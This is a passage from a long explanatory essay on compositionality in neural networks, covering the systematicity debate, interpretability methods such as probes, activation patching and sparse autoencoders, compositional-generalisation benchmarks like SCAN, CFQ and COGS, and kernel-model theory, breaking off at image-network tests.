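# Compositionality in neural networks: how models combine concepts, and what this means for interpreting them

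## What compositionality means and how researchers look inside a network

A system is compositional if how it handles a whole follows from how it handles the parts and how the parts combine. The idea comes from the study of language. Most English speakers have never encountered the sentence "the plumber tickled the senator", but they understand it immediately because they know the words and how English combines a subject, a verb and an object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the traditional view is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Philosophers often call this Frege's principle, after the logician Gottlob Frege, but *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) points out that Frege never formulated it and that his former student Rudolf Carnap was the first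 to do so.

Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, consist of many simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units until the outputs are good. Engineers do not write in a grammar or a set of concepts, but training may still produce reusable parts and regular ways of combining them. Whether training does this matters a good deal for interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network arrives at its outputs.

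### Systematicity and the 1988 challenge

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". This ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called systematicity. A tourist who relies on a phrase book lacks it. They may know how to ask where the station is but not how to say that it is closed, because they learn each phrase separately. Compositionality would explain why native speakers have this ability. If "John", "loves" and "Mary" each contribute the same meaning to both sentences, then a person who knows the three words and the rule for combining them can understand the second sentence without having to learn it separately.

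The explanation has limits. Nobody can work out that "kicked the bucket" means "died" from the words alone. Systematicity can also exist without compositionality, as a chess example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. The notation "Nb5" records that a knight moved to the square b5 but not where it came from. Players can still follow any game written this way, including games they have never seen, because they keep track of the board. The principle also has no content until someone specifies what counts as a part and as a rule. Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that a theorist who can freely choose the syntactic operations can make any assignment of meanings compositional. Researchers making claims about networks therefore have to name the parts in advance, and they usually choose concepts, meaning properties or entities that a person could name, such as red, triangle or Japan.

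In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, turned systematicity into an argument against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reconstructs the argument in steps, which in shortened form run:

1. Thought is systematic, and this is a psychological law. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
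2. An adequate theory of the mind must explain why the law holds.
3. Only one explanation is available: thoughts consist of symbols that keep their meaning from one thought to the next, and mental processes respond to the arrangement of those symbols.
4. A connectionist theory either adopts this explanation or rejects it.
5. If it adopts the explanation, it merely describes how a brain implements a symbol system.
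6. If it rejects the explanation, it leaves systematicity unexplained.

The conclusion is that connectionism cannot replace the symbolic theory of mind. Under this argument, a network can be systematic, but someone could just as well build one that represents John loving Mary and cannot represent Mary loving John. Suppose one unit stands for "John as the lover" and another for "John as the beloved". Within the network, these units have no more in common than any other pair, so having the first gives no reason to expect the second.

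Critics objected to the word "law". Robert Hadley argued in 1997 that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, since a symbolic program can also have gaps if its programmer puts them there. David Chalmers had argued in 1993 that the reasoning proves too much, because it rests on basic features of all networks and so would also count against networks that implement symbol systems.

The reply that matters most for later work on networks came from the connectionist Paul Smolensky, who rejected step 5. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) built on distributed representation, where a pattern over many units stands for one item and each unit takes part in many patterns. The tensor product representation extends this to structure by spreading both a word and its role in the sentence over the same units. Simple operations can still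 recover each word exactly, provided the structure is not too large for the network. Even so, no unit or group of units is the symbol "John". Smolensky also denied that this was just a symbol system on different hardware, since the network would satisfy many soft constraints in parallel, while a symbol system applies rules one after another. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that these parts were constituents only in an extended sense, and that parts a network could recover but did not literally contain were ill suited to explain systematic thinking. Chalmers and others disagreed, and philosophers never settled the point.

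Researchers can now use language models to test step 3. The architecture of these models guarantees no more than that of neural networks in 1988 did; Russin and colleagues note that the features Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to are largely unchanged. If the models handle new sentences systematically without processing them compositionally, then the symbolic explanation is not the only one. If they do process sentences compositionally, the argument still holds, and the question becomes how training produced the parts.

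### Behaviour, representation and use

People often confuse three claims about compositionality. A model *behaves* compositionally when it gives correct outputs for new combinations of familiar parts. It *represents* the parts when its internal numbers contain separate, reusable information about each one. It *uses* them when that information helps produce the output. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) criticise most benchmarks for testing only behaviour, although Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations.

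A toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans shows how much the first two can differ. It has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences of the form "a is F". Suppose one speaker knows the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the hundred sentences separately. No behavioural test on those sentences can tell the two speakers apart. Evans proposed teaching both a new name in a single sentence and seeing whether they understood it with the other nine predicates. This works if the tester knows what the speaker has already encountered, but outsiders rarely know that about a large language model trained on much of the internet.

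Shortcuts are harder to detect than memorised answers. Psychologists once tested whether animals understood "same" and "different" by showing them, for example, two red shapes and asking them to choose between two blue shapes and a mixed pair. Some animals succeeded by responding to the amount of variety in the display instead of the relation between the shapes. Networks can also use shortcuts. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The model predicted the next turn extremely well, even though the street map implied by its predictions contained roads that could not exist. When the experimenters forced detours, the share of valid routes dropped sharply.

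A network can also represent the parts of a problem without using them. Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a task that recombined hidden variables. They could read those variables off the model's internal state, but the model still failed on unfamiliar combinations. A wrong answer therefore does not show that the parts are missing, because a later stage of the network may fail to use them.

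### Layers, hidden states and attention

Most language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token position. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. In LLaMA 2 7B, a mid-sized open model from 2023, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, an output layer converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token.

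Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small network then transforms each position separately. Attention matters most for composition because it lets words affect one another. The layer multiplies the hidden state at each position by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind is available there, and the value holds the content to pass on. For positions i and j, the layer computes the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ, which is large when the query and key match. It divides this by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and converts the results into weights wᵢⱼ that add up to one for each i. Position i then receives the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ.

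In "John loves Mary", a query at the position of "Mary" that matches verbs would give most of the weight to "loves", and the value from that position could mark Mary as the one somebody loves. In a standard language model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so "John" cannot receive anything from "Mary". Training determines what the queries and keys encode, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

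### Concepts as directions

If a network does represent parts, the next thing to ask is what form they take in a hidden state. Most current work starts from the linear representation hypothesis. As *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) puts it, each concept has its own vector, and a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for the concepts present:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

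Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i and aᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. Under this view, the hidden state for a red triangle contains the vector for red plus the vector for triangle, and the hidden state for a red square contains the same red vector.

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word vectors in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if a fixed step separated male words from female ones. The early evidence was patchy. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form looks false, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days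 of the week on a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues seem right to conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset.

If a model composes meanings by adding vectors, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same sum, so something else must record who loves whom. Recording which property or word belongs to which object or role is called the binding problem.

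A hidden state also has far fewer dimensions than there are concepts to store. One proposed solution is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their vectors overlap. In the simplest case, three concepts share a plane. Each has a vector of length one, 120 degrees from the others, and is measured by the dot product of its vector with the hidden state. If only the first concept is present, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a unit that sets negative numbers to zero removes the interference. If two are present, both measure 0.5 and the third measures −1, so the result is weaker but still correct. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every measurement is 0, so the information is lost. Superposition therefore works when few of the stored concepts occur together. An unusual combination may bring together concepts whose vectors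 overlap, because training puts little pressure on the network to separate concepts that rarely occur together.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) explains that if the vectors representing concepts need only be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) adds that the stored concepts can also remain linearly readable. But this overlap means that single units rarely correspond to single concepts, so inspecting a network one unit at a time is a poor way to find its parts.

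### Four tools

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's hidden states. A researcher collects hidden states from one layer, labels each by whether the input contains the concept, and trains the probe to predict the label. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs. A linear probe also gives a direction in the space of hidden states. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the model uses it, since probes can recover properties unrelated to the model's task. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the researcher may have labelled the wrong concept. In OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy reached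 99% when Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours".

The **logit lens** needs no training. It feeds a hidden state from a middle layer directly to the model's own output layer, which scores every token as though the model had stopped there. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country that contains Mount Fuji. If "Japan" scores highly in the middle layers and "Tokyo" overtakes it in later ones, the model has probably represented the intermediate step. Concepts that no single token expresses are hard to see this way. Middle layers may also encode information in a form that the output layer cannot decode, so a meaningless list of top-scoring tokens is weak evidence that the information is absent. A high score for "Japan" also doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

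Testing whether a network's output depends on a hidden state requires an intervention, such as activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", copies a hidden state from the second run into the same place in the first, lets the computation continue, and measures how the output changes. If the output changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the copied state contained something the output depends on. It is less clear what that was, since a whole hidden state contains much besides the country. A patch that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Patching can also create a combination of states that no real input would produce.

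**Sparse autoencoders.** Probes and patches test concepts that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on a very large number of unlabeled hidden states and learns to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then name these directions, called SAE features, by looking at the texts that activate them. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, one feature responded to words beginning with "w". In Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge. Showing that effect required an intervention, because the dictionary alone doesn't show how a feature affects the output. The method also assumes the linear picture. Its training rewards accurate rewriting with few directions but doesn't require each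 direction to match a basic concept, so a single feature for "red triangle" can work as well as separate features for red and triangle.

### What an explanation by parts would cover

Suppose a model handles sentences made of a subject, a verb and an object, with a thousand possible nouns and a thousand verbs. That makes a billion possible sentences. If the model composes them by a rule, researchers who understand the rule and the two thousand words can explain all billion, including those nobody has run through the model. They can also predict how the model will handle a new sentence, then check. If the model treats each combination in its own way, they can't reliably infer how it handles "Mary loves John" from how it handles "John loves Mary", and they have to study each new sentence separately.

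This depends on all three claims. Correct behaviour alone does not reveal which parts to explain, and an account of parts that the model represents but never uses would predict the wrong outputs. Intermediate cases are also possible and seem the most likely. English has rules, but it also has about twenty-five thousand idioms that speakers learn one at a time, by the linguist Ray Jackendoff's estimate. A network could similarly combine concepts by rule for most inputs and store exceptions for the rest. Researchers would then have to find out where the exceptions are before relying on the rule for inputs they have not examined.

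## How networks perform on new combinations of familiar parts

Researchers usually test whether a network behaves compositionally by leaving some combinations of parts out of its training data and then testing it on them. The training data still has to contain every part, or a wrong answer might only mean that the network never learned one of them.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built an influential test of this kind called SCAN. A network reads a command in simplified English and writes out a sequence of actions. Take the command "jump opposite left after walk around left". To "walk around left" is to turn left and walk, four times over. To "jump opposite left" is to turn left twice and then jump. "After" means that the second half of the command comes first, so the correct output is:

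LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

SCAN has 20,910 commands, all built from 13 words. In one version of the test, Lake and Baroni kept the one-word command "jump" in the training data and removed every longer command containing it. The training data still included all the commands without "jump", such as "walk twice" and "run around left". They then tested whether the network could carry out the commands they had removed. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out what "jump twice" means.

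### Early failures on SCAN, CFQ and COGS

Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of the recurrent network, a design that reads a sentence one word at a time and was standard before transformers. The best variant got 1.2% of the "jump" commands left out of training right. When they left out a random fifth of all commands instead, the best variant scored 99.8%. Networks trained on only 4% of the commands still scored about 93%, so they were not just memorising whole commands.

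The same experiment with "turn left" gave a very different result, 90.3%. The left-turn action also appears in the output for "walk left" and many other commands, so the network had been trained on longer sequences containing it, whereas the jump action appeared only with the bare command. The hidden states fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", but the closest command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. If a network doesn't represent "jump" and "run" similarly, what it has learned about "run twice" doesn't help it with "jump twice".

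Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy only to 38.3%, and it took 32 such commands to reach 88.4%. This suggests that the problem was not only that a command seen on its own may give no evidence that one can jump twice. The network also made some strange errors despite its good "turn left" score. In a typical run, it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

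Networks also did poorly on longer outputs. Those trained on sequences of up to 22 actions scored at most 20.8% on sequences of 24 to 48. Forcing the best network to produce the correct number of actions raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping too early caused much of the error, but not all of it.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), João Loula and colleagues, including Lake and Baroni, then designed versions of the test in which every word was familiar from longer commands and only the combination, such as "jump around right", was new. They found more evidence of systematic behaviour but still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose.

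The choice of what to remove from the training data matters a good deal, and Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, tried to make it less arbitrary. They wrote 443 rules that generate questions, mostly about films, along with the database query that answers each one. Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions and lists the rules used to generate each. Individual rules are called "atoms", and groups of rules that apply together are called "compounds". An algorithm splits the questions so that the training and test sets have almost the same atoms but very different compounds. For example, a network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

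They measured the difference between the two sets as

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have nothing in common. For atoms α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds it is 0.1, which makes the presence of a compound in training matter much more than its frequency: a share of 1% enters the sum as 0.01^0.1, or about 0.63, while a share of zero enters as zero.

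The three designs, two of them transformers, scored 97–99% on a random split and 15–19% on the splits with the greatest compound divergence. Accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Divergence explained more than 80% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11–22%. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. On a question about who "executive produced and edited" three films, the best system ignored "executive produced".

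*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) used sentences closer to ordinary English, which networks had to translate into logical formulas. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and only as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on familiar patterns and 16–35% on new combinations. Scores on new combinations also varied by 6–8 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting point, which suggests that the training data did not determine which generalisation a network would learn.

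In COGS, 18 of the 21 kinds of new combination put a known word into a known structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that these require little more than filling in a fixed template. The other three need a new structure. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training and only as subjects in the test. SLOG, a 2023 extension by Li and colleagues, adds 17 structural categories. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), Li and colleagues sorted these into four groups: deeper nesting, modifiers in new positions, relative clauses, and questions with words like "who".

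Some of the failures on COGS may reflect the notation it requires more than the network's grasp of meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of that notation that strongly affect the scores. A network could therefore work out who ate what and still fail because it wrote the formula in the wrong form.

### Training a network to learn new words

A person who doesn't understand "jump twice" can draw on years of practice learning other new words, but the networks above had no such practice. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a small transformer this practice through meta-learning, training it on many different learning tasks so that it would get better at learning.

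Each task, or episode, used a new artificial language. In the language reserved for testing, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words are functions. "Dax fep" gives three red circles, "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green, and "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red, because "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it. The network received up to 14 worked examples and had to produce the circles for a new phrase. Its weights changed during the 100,000 training episodes but not during the test, so it had to infer the words' meanings from the examples.

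Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the new phrases correctly. The network scored 82.4% when they sampled from its possible answers, and its best run scored 100% when they took the most probable answer each time. When the correct output was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

The network's errors also resembled people's. People sometimes translated each word into one circle, as if "fep" were a colour, and this accounted for 24.4% of their errors and 56.3% of the network's. They also tended to keep the circles in the order of the words when "kiki" should have reversed them. But Lake and Baroni had mixed such errors into the training answers at about the human rate, so the resemblance shows that a standard transformer can imitate both people's use of the rules and their errors, not that the errors have the same cause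 in people and the network.

Lake and Baroni's results on the older benchmarks, which involved no human data, are more informative. Meta-learning cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" test and from 6.08% to 0.87% on the 18 word-based categories of COGS. Since the ordinary transformer already got about 94% of those COGS cases right, the transformer design alone can't explain the low scores of 2020. But the meta-trained network got every item wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on the three structural categories of COGS. They concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the phrases within it are new.

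### Do the critics' objections hold?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that even this narrower success is overstated. They found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes use a set of function rules that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which word stands for which function and which colour. The network might therefore have learned to recognise familiar sets of rules. This is a fair criticism of how new the episodes were, but it doesn't show that the network memorised the answers, because it still had to infer from the examples what each word did.

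The errors they found are harder to dismiss. In one episode, the word for "twice" appeared in only one example, where a colour followed by the words for "thrice" and "twice" produced six circles. Other examples showed that the word for "thrice" tripled the circles, so the word for "twice" had to double them. The network often tripled them instead, and it answered only 41% of the episode's questions correctly.

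Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, ran a broader test of the version of the network trained only on correct answers, using 100 randomly generated phrases in Lake and Baroni's test language. The network answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under some assignments, and 25 under none.

In one of the failures, the phrase differed by a single colour word from one the network had passed in the original test. The network got the new phrase right only 46% of the time, or 70% if a second defensible reading is also accepted. That ambiguity can't explain why accuracy depended on the colour. Counting only the first reading as correct, the network scored 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. A network that applied the same rule to every colour should do about equally well on both.

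Goodale and Mascarenhas also retrained the network without any rules whose output had length four. It could then no longer reliably learn to repeat a circle four times. This seems to me the most damaging result for the claim of systematicity, because the network had trained on both shorter and longer outputs. They did not test people on the new phrases, and the original participants made plenty of mistakes, so the comparison with humans remains open. But their experiments do show that this network's success depends on details that are irrelevant to a general rule.

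### Language models

The networks discussed so far learned only from their task. A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text, and *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests that this training may itself be a kind of meta-learning. To predict some passages, the model must combine concepts or reasoning steps that are new in those passages, which would give it practice at learning from its input.

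Pretraining certainly helps on the old benchmarks. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two open models with seven to eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, further on each benchmark's training data. Their best scores compare with the early ones as follows:

| Test | Best early score | Best score of the two models |
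|---|---|---|
| CFQ, splits with the greatest compound divergence | 18.9% | 83.9% |
| COGS, new combinations | 35% | 83.9% |
| SCAN, longer action sequences | 20.8% | 23.4% |

The longer sequences remain almost as hard as they were for recurrent networks. Fu and Liu also found that when models trained to imitate the correct outputs got a new combination wrong, they often used a structure from training instead. They did this less when they were rewarded for getting the whole answer right.

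These benchmarks measure only models' outputs. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared the outputs of 12 older models with their hidden states. One task relies on the fact that a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant is not a small animal. Another uses adjectives such as "alleged", since arresting an alleged thief doesn't imply arresting a thief. In a third, a model has to recognise that a trenchcoat is a coat and a turncoat isn't.

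Performance was erratic. On the task with adjectives like "alleged", LLaMA 2 7B scored 78 out of 100, but its instruction-tuned version scored 18. Yet probes could predict the correct answers to the first two tasks from every model's hidden states with above-chance accuracy, usually best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models represent compositional structure reliably but don't reliably turn it into correct answers.

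That may be right, but the evidence from both the elephant task and the probes has gaps. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33 on the task, which is the score a model gets on a balanced yes-or-no test by giving the same answer every time. Those models' answers probably did not depend on the question at all. The probes could have picked up something simpler than composition. "Alleged" determines the correct answer whatever noun follows it, so a probe that detects only the adjective would also beat chance. Dhar and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, and they say that their results cannot show whether the models use this information.

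In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) had models write down the rule that maps strings to grids. Each string has four letters, and each letter has two possible values and determines four cells of a four-by-four grid. The model is given all 16 possible strings with their grids and writes a program that reproduces them. A program that builds the grid letter by letter needs only eight entries, one for each letter value, while a program that uses none of this structure lists all 16 examples.

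Xu and colleagues score a program by its size L, which is the number of letters and cells in its entries plus 20 for each wrong grid. The compact version has an L of 40 (eight entries with one letter and four cells each), and the full list has an L of 320 (16 entries with four letters and 16 cells each). The score is 100 × (320 − L)/(320 − 40), with L kept between 40 and 320.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57 when it controlled a two-by-two block, 27 for a column and less than 1 for four scattered cells. The structure is equally compositional in all four cases, but the model found it easily when the cells that belonged together were next to each other in the text, and hardly ever when they were scattered. Its programs for the scattered cells still made almost no errors, because they listed nearly all the examples,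 so someone who checked only the grids would have missed the failure.

### Harder tests and larger systems

A SCAN command already states which actions to take and in what order. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that tasks like this leave out much of what makes new combinations difficult. In their task, TranSGrid, a network receives two six-by-six boards of digits and must find a sequence of moves that turns one into the other. The moves shift rows and columns or rotate small blocks, so a later move can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one.

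Qi and colleagues trained seven small transformers from scratch on 30 million examples. The largest solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test but only 55.3% of the problems in which moves interact in this way, and 15.8% of the hardest. It solved 54.3% of the medium problems even though these were no longer than the training problems, so length was not the only obstacle. When they reduced the interactions between moves, or gave the network all but the last move, performance returned to roughly the level of the ordinary test. A high score on SCAN is therefore weak evidence of how well a network handles problems where parts affect each other. Performance was still rising steeply with size, however, and these networks are tiny by the standards of late 2026.

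Many current systems also avoid giving the network the whole problem at once. They run the model inside a harness, a program that decides what text the model receives at each step and what happens to its output. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness that keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. Each call then contains a short, familiar problem, even though the full task may be unlike anything in training.

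They trained an open Qwen model on short tasks, with and without the harness, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, performance on the short and long tasks rose together. Without it, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. The harness also helped the model transfer a strategy between subjects, for instance from matching texts by writing style to matching mathematics problems. Much of the combining happens in readable code, which makes it easier to interpret, but the result doesn't show how the network combines concepts within a single call.

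The strongest models now outperform most predictions based on the early failures. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair was changed into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. Many puzzles require several rules at once. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Some systems built on neural networks can therefore combine rules in new ways, though these scores don't show how they do it.

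### Why a correct output does not identify its cause

A model may give the right answer to a supposedly new combination because it has seen that combination before. Lake and Baroni could rule this out for SCAN's original networks because they chose all the training data. Outsiders can rarely do so for language models, a problem that Xu and colleagues call combination leakage. Even without a copy of the benchmark, the training data may contain a single sentence that answers a two-hop question, which should require a model to look up one fact and use it to find another.

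A network can also reach the right answer through a shortcut. On its best run, the meta-trained network of 2023 got every phrase in the original test right, but its accuracy on a similar phrase depended on the colour yellow. The original answers gave no sign of this, and Goodale and Mascarenhas discovered it only by changing something that should not have mattered. Such checks can expose a shortcut, but a network that passes them may still be using a different one.

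What counts as a new combination is also often unclear. When Lake and Baroni trained a network on 2% of the SCAN commands, it got about 54% of the rest right. But every test command without "and" or "after" also appeared in the training data, either alone or as half of a longer command. The network had seen both halves of "walk twice and jump left" and only had to join them. Whether that is a new combination depends on whether the parts are words or phrases. Keysers and colleagues' divergence measure treats newness as a matter of degree, but it requires a record of the rules behind every training example, which doesn't exist for ordinary text.

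## What training data must contain for a network to generalise to new combinations

The networks in Lake and Baroni's SCAN experiments handled new commands containing "turn left" far better than new commands containing "jump" because of what the training data contained. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) worked out exactly how training data shape generalisation in simple learners called kernel models. A kernel model converts each input into a vector by a fixed transformation, and training adjusts only the readout weights, which turn that vector into an output. Most networks also change the transformation as they learn, but a very wide network, or one that starts with large weights, changes it so little that a kernel model describes the network well.

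### Why these models can only add

The theory assumes that each input is a combination of parts, such as a colour and a shape, and that the similarity of two inputs (the dot product of their vectors) depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. The simplest vectors with this property have one entry for every possible part, which is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it isn't. An infinitely wide network with random weights preserves the property. The readout weights start at zero and are trained by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the error.

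The output of such a model is a weighted sum over the training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ)

Here K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the input and training example i, and training determines the numbers aᵢ. If inputs have two parts, K can take only three values: κ₀ when two inputs share nothing, κ₁ when they share one part and κ₂ when they share both. So every training example contributes κ₀ (times its aᵢ). An example that shares the first part with the input contributes an extra κ₁ − κ₀, and so does one that shares the second. An example that shares both contributes both extras plus a further κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀, which brings its total to κ₂. Grouping the sum in this way gives

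f(z₁, z₂) = c + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

where c is a constant, f₁ depends only on the first part and f₂ only on the second. The last term, f₁₂, comes entirely from training examples with the same two parts as the input. A new combination has no such examples, so the term is zero and the model can only add a value for each part.

Lippl and Stachenfeld prove the same for any number of parts. The output is a sum of values, one for each part and one for each conjunction (group of parts) that appears in training. They call such a function conjunction-wise additive. Suppose the training data contain large red squares and small red triangles but no large triangles. For a large red triangle, the model can use values for "large and red" and "red and triangle", but it has no value for "large and triangle".

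A small example shows what this allows. Each of two parts is 0 or 1, and the model trains on (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). A purely additive model, with no f₁₂, must predict

f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0)

If the task is addition, this gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which is correct. If the task is to output 1 when the parts differ and 0 when they match, the three training outputs are again 0, 1 and 1, so the prediction is still 2, but the correct answer is 0.

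No learner could distinguish the two tasks using only those three examples, so the error alone is a weak criticism. The limit is clearer in a task called transitive equivalence. Six items are split into two hidden groups, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and the model must judge whether two items are in the same group. Training pairs can determine the answer for a new pair. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Suppose the new pairs are (A,C) and (D,F), which match, and (A,F) and (D,C), which don't. An additive model's outputs for the two matching pairs have the same total as its outputs for the other two, because both totals contain f₁(A), f₁(D), f₂(C) and f₂(F). No amount of training can therefore make it give positive outputs to both matching pairs and negative outputs to both of the others. A kernel model can do the similar-looking task of judging which of two items ranks higher,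 because subtracting one rank from the other is additive.

### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

Even when a task is additive, a kernel model may produce the wrong values for new combinations. Gradient descent from zero finds the readout weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training data, and these weights usually use every available term. Some of the output on the training data therefore comes from f₁₂, which is zero for new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

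In their example, the model sees two symbols that stand for numbers from −4 to 4 and must output the sum. Training includes only pairs in which at least one number is 0. The model learns these perfectly, but for every new pair it predicts the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is how many of the symbols appear with every other symbol in training (here just one) and S is the share of the representation that encodes each single part. If the representation encodes only single parts, S is 0.5 and m is 1, so there is no leak. If a fifth of it encodes the pair, S is 0.4 and m is two-thirds, and the model predicts about 3.3 for 3 + 2. Pairing three symbols with all the others raises m to 0.86. Depth makes the leak worse in networks with random weights. In the limit of infinite depth, those with the common ReLU units (which set negative numbers to zero) encode only whole combinations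 and become look-up tables.

A shortcut bias arises when something simpler than the rule predicts most of the training data. Suppose an input has a context and two features, and the answer is X or Y. The first feature determines the answer in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2. Each feature has six values, three indicating X and three indicating Y. A kernel model can represent this rule by storing a value for each pair of context and relevant feature. But if the training data leaves out every input whose first feature indicates Y and whose second indicates X, two-thirds of the remaining answers are X in context 1 and two-thirds are Y in context 2. The model can then get most of the training data right from the context alone and memorise the rest. That strategy is always wrong on the omitted inputs. The kernel models scored 100% or 0% on them, depending on how strongly the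 fixed transformation encoded pairs of parts.

### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on three kinds of image network: convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters; residual networks, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it; and Vision Transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They used handwritten digits or small photographs in place of the symbols.

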